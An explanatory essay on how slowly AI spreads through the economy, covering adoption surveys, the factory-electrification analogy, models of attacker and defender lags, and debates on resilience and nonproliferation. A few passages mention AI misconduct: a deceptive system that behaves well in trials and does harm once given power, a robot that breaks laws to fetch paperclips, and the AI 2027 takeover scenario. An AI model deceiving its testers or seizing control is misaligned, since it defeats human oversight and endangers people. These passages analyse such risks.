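# Slow AI diffusion and its effects on benefits, misuse and defence

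## What slow diffusion means and how it is measured

Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through a society, together with the changes in organisations, habits and law that the spread requires. People disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will diffuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, however quickly AI systems themselves improve. They set out this slow-diffusion view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

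A group's adoption lag is the time between an AI capability becoming available and that group using it effectively. Even if AI spreads slowly overall, this lag differs between groups. A hospital may have to wait for a regulator, while an office worker can sign up in the first week and a fraudster needs nobody's permission. Whether slow diffusion helps or hurts depends a good deal on which groups have the longest lags.

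### The four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people tend to treat as one when they talk about "AI progress". A translation app at a doctor's surgery illustrates all four. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, in this case the large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and can translate, among many other things. *Innovation* is the development of products that people and businesses can use, such as a phone app built on the model. *Adoption* is the decision of one person, team or firm to use the product. The receptionist tries the app with a patient who speaks little English, finds that it works and keeps using it. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Other surgeries copy the idea, health authorities decide who is responsible for a mistranslated dose, managers renegotiate contracts with interpreters,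 and staff learn when not to use the app.

Invention and innovation can move quickly in a case like this. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that language models have made a translation app fairly trivial to build, and the receptionist's decision takes an afternoon. But contracts, liability rules and habits take years to change. The two authors base their argument on these slower changes, so they think it would hold however fast AI methods improved. They also expect innovation to be slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences and a product has to be improved through real use, as with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades.

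There is some direct evidence of long lags in decisions with serious consequences. An earlier review covered about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or suffer, such as who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of mistreatment. Most used simple statistical models of a kind that is decades old. Few used more complex machine learning, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. This lag is real, but it comes from the areas where caution is easiest to defend, so it is not good evidence of how quickly AI will be adopted for work like a receptionist's.

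Some readers have misunderstood the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that they never meant mundane or predictable, and point to the harms of chatbot companionship and flattery, which surprised most observers. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that sets its own course whatever people and institutions do.

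### The electric factory

The best-known historical evidence that diffusion takes decades is economic historian Paul David's account of the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations in 1881. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how a factory of that period took its power from one massive steam engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Electric motors were an obvious improvement, but by 1899 they supplied only about 5% of the mechanical drive in manufacturing, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). The share was 11% by 1904 and passed half only around 1920.

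Factory owners had a sensible reason to wait, because their steam-driven plants still worked and scrapping them was unprofitable. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how many owners meanwhile kept the shafts and belts and added electric motors, each turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This "group drive" left the factory much as it was.

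The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, walls no longer needed bracing, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could line machines up in the order of the work, and materials moved through faster. Workers could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, starting nearly 40 years after Edison's first stations.

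Even in this standard example, the lag varied with who was adopting and when, so it may carry over to AI only in part. Some of the delay had nothing to do with factory layout. Electricity from the regional utilities became much cheaper in real terms only after 1914–1917, and a person with a free chatbot does not face that wait. The surge also coincided with the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped to push hourly industrial wages, relative to other prices, 50 to 70% above their level of a decade earlier. Followers also went faster than the pioneer. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones, since they could copy a finished system and avoid the earlier mistakes.

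David cautioned against treating the electric curve as a forecast, because the path of a new technology depends on private decisions and public policies that people have yet to make. He did draw a more general lesson, that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has spread to more than half of production. Suppose the new method cuts costs by a fraction s, and a share f of production uses it. Average cost is then 1 − sf, and productivity grows at s × (the rate at which f rises) ÷ (1 − sf). On a standard S-shaped curve, f rises fastest at one half, but the divisor keeps shrinking as f grows, so productivity growth peaks somewhat later. Slow productivity growth early on is therefore to be expected whether or not a technology will eventually matter enormously, and can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

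### Availability, adoption and intensity

Suppose every surgery receptionist in the country has a phone that can run the translation app, but only 40% have ever used it, and those who have use it for one conversation in twenty. Availability is then 100%, adoption is 40%, and the app handles 2% of conversations. All three figures are correct, so people can make AI seem widespread or rare by choosing which one to cite.

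An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. That figure made headlines, but Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to another result from the same study, that this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The study also compared generative AI with the personal computer, which only 20% of people had taken up within three years of its mass-market launch. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that computers were expensive, unlike chatbots, and that the comparison ignored hours of use. They thought generative AI might well be spreading more slowly than the PC did when measured by hours.

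The economists behind the survey kept asking. By late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, put use at 45% of adults aged 18 to 64, with 10% of employed people using it every workday. The latest round, from August 2026, is in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*:

- 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 use generative AI for some purpose.
- 40.5% of employed respondents use it for work.
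- They spend 5.3% of all work hours using it, and save an estimated 2.1% of all work hours.

Dividing the hours by the users gives about 13% of the average user's working time, or roughly five hours of a 40-hour week. That is much more than occasional use, but still a small part of all the work people do.

The trend is upward but not smooth. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, shows the share of work hours spent using generative AI rising from 4.1% to 6.3% between roughly the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. (The starting figure is above the top of the range in the original study, so the two don't form one series.) *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed respondents used it for work in May 2026. Both measures were lower in August. One quarter's dip in a survey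 of this kind is weak evidence of a reversal, particularly when polling by Ipsos and Epoch AI, a research group, shows a sharp rise. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman) reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. That poll counts use for any purpose, so people may be forming a daily habit mostly outside their jobs.

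Use of generative AI varies within occupations, so two people doing nearly the same work can have very different adoption lags. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations, according to the summary in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

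Diffusion is slow partly because of how people take up new tools. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology newsletter, 2026), technology studies scholar Lee Vinsel describes adoption as a process of spreading information and learning, in which a few enthusiasts show what is possible and most people wait until the usefulness is obvious. Vinsel finds the adoption of generative AI so far entirely ordinary, even boring.

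### Counting firms

For businesses the published figures are much further apart, and most of the disagreement comes from what each source counts.

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The rate rose because firms that used AI for marketing or accounting could now say so, not because of a wave of adoption. Even the new question may miss a lot of use. The main European survey lists eight specific technologies, and a manager who answers no to "AI" might answer yes to "speech recognition". The St. Louis Fed paper projects from European patterns that about 34% of American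 firms would report some use in early 2025, twice the rate the broader Census question found later that year.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the rate was 17% to 20%, and 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Those expectations were about right, or slightly low, as the rate for the two weeks to 4 October 2026 was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The wording then changed again after an executive order, and the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026) wondered in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* whether the new term would disturb the results, but so far it seems to have had little effect.

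Other sources measure adoption differently. The payments company Ramp measures the share of businesses in its transaction data that paid for an AI product in a given month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) puts that share at more than half, but Ramp's customers may be keener on software than the average firm. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia whether their firms actively use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey of American executives that weights each firm by its number of employees.

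*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest measure of adoption. A language model read the annual filings of large listed companies, where false statements are illegal, and scored each company from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI at the core of its strategy and finances). However, a company can use AI heavily without mentioning it in its filings.

| Source | Share | Of what | Period |
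| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census survey, in Kent Applied | 25.0% | US businesses with employees | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 |
| Ramp, in Benaich | 55.9% | Businesses in Ramp's data | September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Firms in four countries | Published February 2026 |
| Executive survey, in Allen | 78% | US workforce, by employer | November 2025 |
| Yu and colleagues, scores 4 and 5 | 21% | S&P 500 companies | 2025 |
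| Yu and colleagues, score 5 only | 11% | S&P 500 companies | 2025 |

Much of the gap between the Census figure and the 78% probably arises because the first is a share of firms and the second is a share of workers employed by firms that use AI. If a town has one employer of 900 people and 99 one-person shops, and only the big employer uses AI, then 1% of firms have adopted it but about 90% of the workforce works for an adopter. In the American economy, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but provide about 27% of jobs. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. In Willison's averages of the Census data to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, against 23.3% of those with one to four. Allen treats the 78% as an upper limit on how many people have access to AI tools at work, which makes it closer to a measure of availability.

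Intensity of use is again much lower than adoption. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Among the S&P 500, the share of companies with AI in production or deeper grew quickly, from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, but technology companies account for two-thirds of the deep integration. This series is probably the most relevant to the slow-diffusion view because it comes closest to measuring which companies have reorganised their work around AI and which have only added it to existing processes. Whether the technology or the organisations are holding the other companies back is a separate dispute.

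Nearly all of these numbers are American. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems worldwide in February 2026. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. None of the surveys tries to sample people who use AI to commit crimes, so estimating how long attackers take to adopt it requires other kinds of evidence.

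## What follows if benefits, harms and defences are delayed together

The consistency argument is that anyone who expects job losses to come slowly because organisations change slowly should also expect productivity gains and AI-based defences to come slowly. If a hospital takes six years to reorganise its billing around AI, the billing clerks keep their jobs for longer, and the hospital goes without the savings for just as long. With the same managers and procurement rules, it will probably also be slow to use AI to look for security holes in its own computer systems.

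In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the benefits and risks of AI both come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it.

The effects on jobs and productivity are linked partly by arithmetic, because both depend on how many hours of work AI saves. According to the August 2026 survey estimate, generative AI saves about 2.1% of American work hours. If employers keep everyone on and workers use the saved time as productively as the rest, output rises by about 2.1%. If employers only want the same output as before, they need about 2.1% fewer hours of work. It is therefore hard to justify assuming few saved hours when discussing unemployment and many when discussing growth. Some benefits, such as the value of a new drug, have little to do with hours saved.

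Misuse is different, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) thought that "normal" technology fitted much of the evidence so far, citing average growth, unemployment under 5% and rising employment even among radiologists. But he was far more pessimistic about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026 that they had made two separate arguments. Their forecast for jobs rests on the speed of diffusion, while their view of misuse rests on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) and on society's ability to build up protection. They noted that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. So the consistency argument links jobs, productivity and defence, which all depend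 on organisations, but it covers attacks only if something slows attackers down too.

A delay in defences is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's position. They want society to rely on resilience, its capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt. Much of that work would have to happen in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which are among the places where AI is likely to spread most slowly. They don't expect a smooth transition by default, and they complain that decades of accumulating veto points have left the US government bad at routine policymaking. Their position is coherent only if public money and planning can make defences spread faster than AI in general.

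### Combinations that need an extra premise

Some optimists expect rapid cures and strong AI defences but no shock to employment. If they expect no shock because organisations are slow, they have to explain why hospitals, drug regulators and security departments will be quick.

One option is to drop the assumption that AI will diffuse slowly and rely on job creation to prevent a job shock. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes "alarmed", "patient" and "excited" camps in the debate about AI and work. The patient camp expects adoption to be slow because AI is unreliable and organisations are hard to change. The excited camp expects productivity gains to raise demand for human-centred work and create large numbers of new jobs. Someone in the excited camp can consistently expect both quick cures and no job shock, but must assume that new jobs will appear about as fast as old ones disappear.

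Another possible answer is that a cure needs only a few laboratories to change how they work. This is reasonable for discovering a candidate drug but weaker for the trials, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to refuse, rightly, to let experiments on people scale up as fast as software does. The newsletter post *The pause before the gale* avoids the problem by putting everything on one timetable. Its author expects the productivity and wage gains, the shorter drug-discovery cycles and the AI tutors to arrive after a period in which companies struggle to use what AI can already do.

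The pessimistic counterpart is that mass unemployment comes soon and institutions are too slow to use AI for protection. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, comes close to this. Amodei repeats a prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He grants that diffusion is slow in places but thinks this only delays the effect on jobs, because start-ups can help slow firms adopt AI or put them out of business. Defence against a biological attack cannot be sped up this way, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organising large numbers of people very quickly.

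The argument also depends on the premise that competitors can replace a slow company but nothing can replace a slow public-health system. That seems plausible to a degree, but it doesn't apply to every kind of defence. Amodei himself is more hopeful about defence against cyberattacks, where he thinks defenders might keep up if they invest properly.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, used the consistency argument against a much darker forecast, *AI 2027*. In one ending of this scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems kill everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) pointed out that the same scenario has cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, so people in it would not be limited to today's defences. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could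 surely fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded much of this, including that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could deploy countermeasures quickly enough. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then, and thought that defenders six months behind would probably lose. This premise concerns who has the best AI and has little to do with slow organisations. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that a six-month lag seemed tolerable if the physical infrastructure and the takeover itself would each take years.

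### A model with two lags

A simple, illustrative model helps show when a general slowdown matters. Let A be the attackers' adoption lag and D the defenders', both in years from the day a capability becomes available. If D is larger than A, there is an exposure window of D − A years in which attackers use the capability before defenders have the matching protection in place.

| Change | A | D | Exposure window |
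| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 years |
| Add a year to both lags | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 years |
| Double both lags | 1 | 4 | 3 years |
| Add a year to defenders' lag only | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 years |
| Add three months to attackers' lag only | 0.75 | 2 | 1.25 years |

The effect on the window therefore depends on the kind of delay. If a capability is too expensive for anyone to use in its first year, both sides start a year later and the window stays the same. If everybody takes twice as long over every step, the window doubles. More generally, adding c years to both the defenders' lag D and the attackers' lag A leaves the window at D − A, while multiplying both lags by k changes it to k(D − A). When defenders are ahead, multiplying both lags extends their lead. For example, if defenders need one year and attackers two, doubling both lags increases the defenders' lead from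 one year to two.

Some delays affect only defenders, because attackers such as ransomware gangs don't worry about compliance. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better access to AI, mentions organisations that hold back because unclear rules make them afraid of being found noncompliant.

Nonproliferation policies try to lengthen A by limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Kapoor and Narayanan think such policies can add a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. Adding three months would shorten the example's window from 1.5 years to 1.25, whereas getting defences in place a year sooner would shorten it to six months. On these numbers, they are right to put resilience first. Someone who thought controls could hold attackers back for years would reach a different answer with the same model.

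A longer window does not necessarily mean more harm. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software vulnerabilities as a queue. Vulnerabilities join the queue when someone discovers or creates them, and leave when a defender patches them or an attacker exploits them. In one illustrative case, five vulnerabilities arrived per unit of time and attackers exploited 2.06. When the researchers made arrivals, attacks and patching all four times as fast, the typical number of open vulnerabilities didn't change, but exploits rose fourfold, to 8.24 per unit of time. When they sped up everything except patching, exploits rose to 13.23, more than six times the original figure.

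There are about 0.41 exploits per new vulnerability in both balanced cases and 0.66 when defenders don't get the speed-up. In this model, changing everyone's speed together affects how quickly harm arrives but not the attackers' success rate.

If everything happens at half speed, each vulnerability stays open for twice as long, but only half as many appear each year, so the total harm is the same but spread over a longer period. This holds only if attackers do everything at half speed, including carrying out attacks. If they adopt a tool late and then use it at full speed, they do roughly twice as much damage in a three-year window as in an 18-month one.

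Treating A and D as two fixed numbers is a large simplification. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes a related model with a single factor for how much AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities. According to the paper, the real effect will vary with the programming language, the maturity of the code and the type of vulnerability. The paper also calls for future models in which defenders choose what to repair and attackers choose what to hit, each responding to the other. Attackers who can pick their targets will go where D is longest, so using an average D understates the danger.

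### One curve, two thresholds

A period of vulnerability can occur even if attackers and defenders adopt AI at the same speed, because a few attackers are enough to cause harm, while protection often has to be widespread.

Suppose adoption on both sides follows one logistic curve, the standard S-shape. The share of adopters at time t is f = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where m is the midpoint and r is the growth rate per year. Rearranging gives the time at which adoption reaches any given share:

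t = m + ln(f / (1 − f)) / r

Suppose 1% adoption is enough for some attacks and broad protection needs 90%. On a logistic curve with annual growth rate r, the log-odds of adoption are about −4.6 at 1% and 2.2 at 90%, so adoption takes about 6.8/r years to rise from one level to the other. That gap is 6.8 years if r = 1 and 13.6 years if r = 0.5. Halving the growth rate doubles the gap, even though adoption slows by the same proportion for everyone.

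The spread of electric motors in American factories between 1899 and 1920 implies an r of about 0.14 and a gap of 48 years. The rise in the Census Bureau's figure for business use of AI between late 2025 and October 2026 implies an r of roughly 0.5 and a gap of 12 to 14 years. Both estimates are crude because each is fitted to only two points, and the Census figure covers AI use of any kind, most of which is unrelated to defence.

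The answer also depends on what share of organisations must be protected. If half is enough, the gap is only 4.6/r. If attackers can use a single unprotected supplier to get into everyone else's systems, the threshold may be more like 99%, and the gap is 9.2/r. Going from 90% to 99% coverage takes slightly longer than going from 50% to 90%.

In practice, the last few per cent of organisations probably adopt AI more slowly than the rest. *Asymmetry by Design* contrasts leading organisations, which have strong commercial reasons to adopt the best AI, with "low-maturity critical actors", which don't. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations at this trailing edge, and observes that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. Some badly defended organisations have presumably been safe only because nobody got round to attacking them. If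 AI gives attackers more capacity, they lose that protection, and the slowest defenders matter more than the typical one.

### Defences with few adopters

Contrary to the threshold argument's assumption, many defences can protect 90% of people without 90% of them adopting anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is defence against phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. They think the most effective defences are email filters, protections built into browsers and operating systems, and training. Of these, only training has to reach each person separately.

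Suppose three email companies handle 90% of all mailboxes. If all three adopt a defence, they protect those mailboxes without users having to act, and D becomes the time that three companies with large security teams take to adopt it. If they need six months, the 1.5-year window in the example disappears. Automatic software updates and banks' systems for stopping suspicious payments work in much the same way. This kind of central deployment is probably the best reason to doubt that slow diffusion in the wider economy means slow defence.

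A defence that only a few organisations need to adopt can be put in place quickly, but someone still has to act. Companies that make DNA to order could check orders for parts of dangerous pathogens. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 such providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and notes that no US federal rule required them to screen. AI companies can also filter their models' output for help with biological weapons. This filtering accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and Amodei worries that competitors will skip it to save money.

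Automatic updates can't fix a vulnerability until someone writes the patch. Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,400 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Repair times were heavy-tailed, meaning very long delays were not rare. A vulnerability can stay open for a year because the few people who maintain the code haven't fixed it, even if the update system can reach every phone in a country within days.

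### Starting before the attackers

D also shrinks if defenders start early. If a defence takes two years to put in place, D is two years only if work begins on the day the capability becomes available. Starting a year earlier cuts D to one year and the example's window to six months, and starting 18 months earlier eliminates the window.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that much of this work can start now. For biological attacks, they suggest screening DNA orders better, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find the gaps. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. As a precedent, they point to automated tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Anyone could download these tools, which have worked for years at a scale no human could match. Defenders had deeper access to their own systems, so they often got more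 out of the tools than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge a less reassuring period in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, doubts that people prepare in this way. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. He added that even after Covid-19, governments neither shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested massively in fast defences. People also have a good reason to wait. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Early preparation is therefore easiest to justify for measures like DNA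 screening, where the dangerous step is known and the measure is useful anyway.

### Which premise is in dispute

People who argue about slow diffusion are often arguing about different parts of this model.

- Those who welcome slowness as time to adapt assume that defenders will use the time, so that D doesn't stretch as much as everything else.
- Those who object to the lost benefits care about the length of the delay itself. Adding a year to every lag leaves the exposure window unchanged, but a patient who dies during that year never gets the cure.
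- Those who expect attackers to adopt first think that A stays short whatever happens to D. Evidence on how fast criminals have taken up AI, and on what defenders have done with early access, bears on this directly.
- Those who worry about gradual, unnoticed change question whether defenders will start at all. The model takes for granted that somebody has recognised the threat.
- Those who dispute whether AI or organisations cause the delay disagree about what better AI would do. If unreliable AI is holding everyone back, better models shorten both lags. If organisations are the obstacle, better models mainly shorten A, which could widen the example's window from 1.5 years to at most two.

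Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advise governments not to wait to find out how soon AI will reach human-level ability. They recommend timing security measures by what AI systems can do, and workforce measures by what is happening in the labour market. This makes sense if attackers adopt new AI capabilities quickly and employers adopt them slowly. If employers are quick as well, governments that wait for labour-market data will respond late.

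## The case that slow diffusion gives society time to adapt

If AI's effects arrive over decades, people have time to notice problems, write rules and retrain. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a more specific view. They think organisations adopt technology cautiously, so the obstacles that slow AI down also expose many of its faults. This doesn't require legislators to be especially quick or wise.

### How organisations catch faults

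The argument's premise is that AI does good or harm mainly when people use it. A diagnostic model, for example, can't misdiagnose anyone until it is used on patients. Managers, doctors and regulators each have a chance to test or refuse it before then.

The main example in "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In tests on old records, it could therefore "predict" sepsis that a doctor had already diagnosed. In hospitals, the tool is supposed to warn doctors before they recognize sepsis, when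 they haven't yet prescribed antibiotics for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that when a model is complex and has many inputs, testers can't foresee all the ways real use will differ from the test. Organisations therefore have good reason to adopt such models slowly for consequential decisions, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often require them to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue.

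The example is only partly reassuring, because caution had not kept the tool out of hospitals, which were already using it when its failures appeared. Slow adoption does limit how many hospitals have a bad tool when someone finds the fault, but that is a smaller benefit than keeping the tool out, and someone still has to compare the tool's warnings with what happened to patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system has to work reliably in minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with major ones. They use this point to challenge a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They give the example of a robot whose owner asks it to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its makers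 would redesign it. They conclude that nobody would trust a machine that took instructions so literally with important decisions.

Trying AI systems on small tasks first helps only if their behaviour there predicts their behaviour in large ones. A deceptive system might behave well in trials and do harm once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and say developers should look for it both before release and during use. But if a system can tell a trial from real use, extra years of trials add little unless the methods for detecting deception also improve.

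Companies also need a reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the cautious company, Waymo, leads the market. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. In social media, competition from TikTok instead pushed other companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. Researchers still dispute how much harm these algorithms do, whereas when a car hits someone, everyone can see whose car it was. Slow diffusion therefore helps society adapt more when people can trace a harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI for consequential tasks too quickly for regulators to step in, though in April 2025 they had seen no example of this.

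### Harms that bypass organisations

In their May 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguished between jobs and misuse in a way that limits the argument that slow diffusion gives society time to adapt. An insurer that wants to replace its claims department has to buy or build a product, change how people work and satisfy regulators. A fraudster who wants to write better scam emails can skip all of this, so Kapoor and Narayanan base their view of misuse on the offence-defence balance and resilience rather than on slow diffusion.

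Their forecast for jobs could be wrong even if their view of misuse is right, and vice versa. If most large companies reorganised around AI within two years, the forecast of slow job losses would be wrong, but defenders might still be ahead of attackers. If AI helped attackers far more than defenders, the view of misuse would be wrong, but the insurer might still take ten years to change its claims department. So low adoption in business surveys doesn't show that the risk of cyberattacks is low, and a wave of AI-assisted fraud isn't evidence that office jobs are about to disappear.

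Slow diffusion therefore gives society time to deal with bad diagnostic tools, unfair hiring software and job losses, but not much time to deal with criminals who use AI.

AI companies could try to slow criminals down by training their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this can be the main defence, because the model often lacks the information that would show a request is harmful. A phishing attack might involve collecting public information about a company's staff, choosing a target and writing a friendly, persuasive email, all of which marketing departments also do. These steps become a crime only when the attacker's own software combines them, and the model that writes the email has no access to that software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals deter casual attackers and reduce harmful output, but they want the main defences to be where attacks arrive,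 such as in email filters.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Their proposals for resilience are broad:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- paying for research on risks, hiring technical experts into government and requiring transparency from developers;
- building early-warning systems, requiring reports of harmful incidents, protecting whistleblowers and giving defenders incentives to adopt AI;
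- promoting competition and open models, and spreading oversight among several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that competition and open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing both cautiously, with governments ready to change course. They think their other recommendations would help regardless of what AI turns out to be.

Kapoor and Narayanan's most practical objection to nonproliferation is that it would be extremely hard to enforce. They write that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material. The basic techniques are public, and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have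 to restrict open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and then paid online access to closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls where the restrictions would stop.

They also think nonproliferation is brittle. If it is the main defence, one theft of a model's parameters or one cheaper training method could undo it. Concentration also brings risks, because applications built on the same model share its weaknesses. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that some safety research needs.

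The remaining objection is about liberty. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who don't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

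The encryption case supports Kapoor and Narayanan only if AI, like encryption, helps defenders more than attackers, which is the point in dispute. They also mention a case that went the other way, in which terrorism with dynamite led Americans to accept more surveillance by the FBI. Their estimate that nonproliferation gains a few months at most is a better argument, but even a few months could be valuable if defenders were already at work. They partly accept this, saying that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

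The weakest part of their case, as they acknowledge, is that governments have done so little of what they recommend. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to get information quickly to the schools and hospitals that need it. They understand the appeal of restricting a handful of AI companies instead, which requires only a decision by the president and puts the burden on the companies that create the risk. Even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides support, they had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026. They expect governments either to invest heavily in resilience or to be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

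*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the latest restatement of Kapoor and Narayanan's view, puts more weight on this problem. They and Rishi Bommasani still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects while AI capabilities keep improving quickly. They call resilience the most neglected component of defence, and say that institutions, though a source of stability, need serious reform. In November 2026 the three launched a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL).

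Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat existing organisations and professions as fixed. Slowing change can provide valuable time, they write, but preserving the status quo for its own sake gets in the way of progress. In a familiar exchange they use as an example, an enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. They think the sceptic is right about the trials but should also ask whether trials could be faster and more efficient. On this view, slowness is useful while people repair their institutions, which includes removing delays that protect nobody.

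### How long to wait when the danger is unknown

Economists have studied the closely related question of how fast a society should adopt a technology when nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous. Three recent models give different answers, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people find out.

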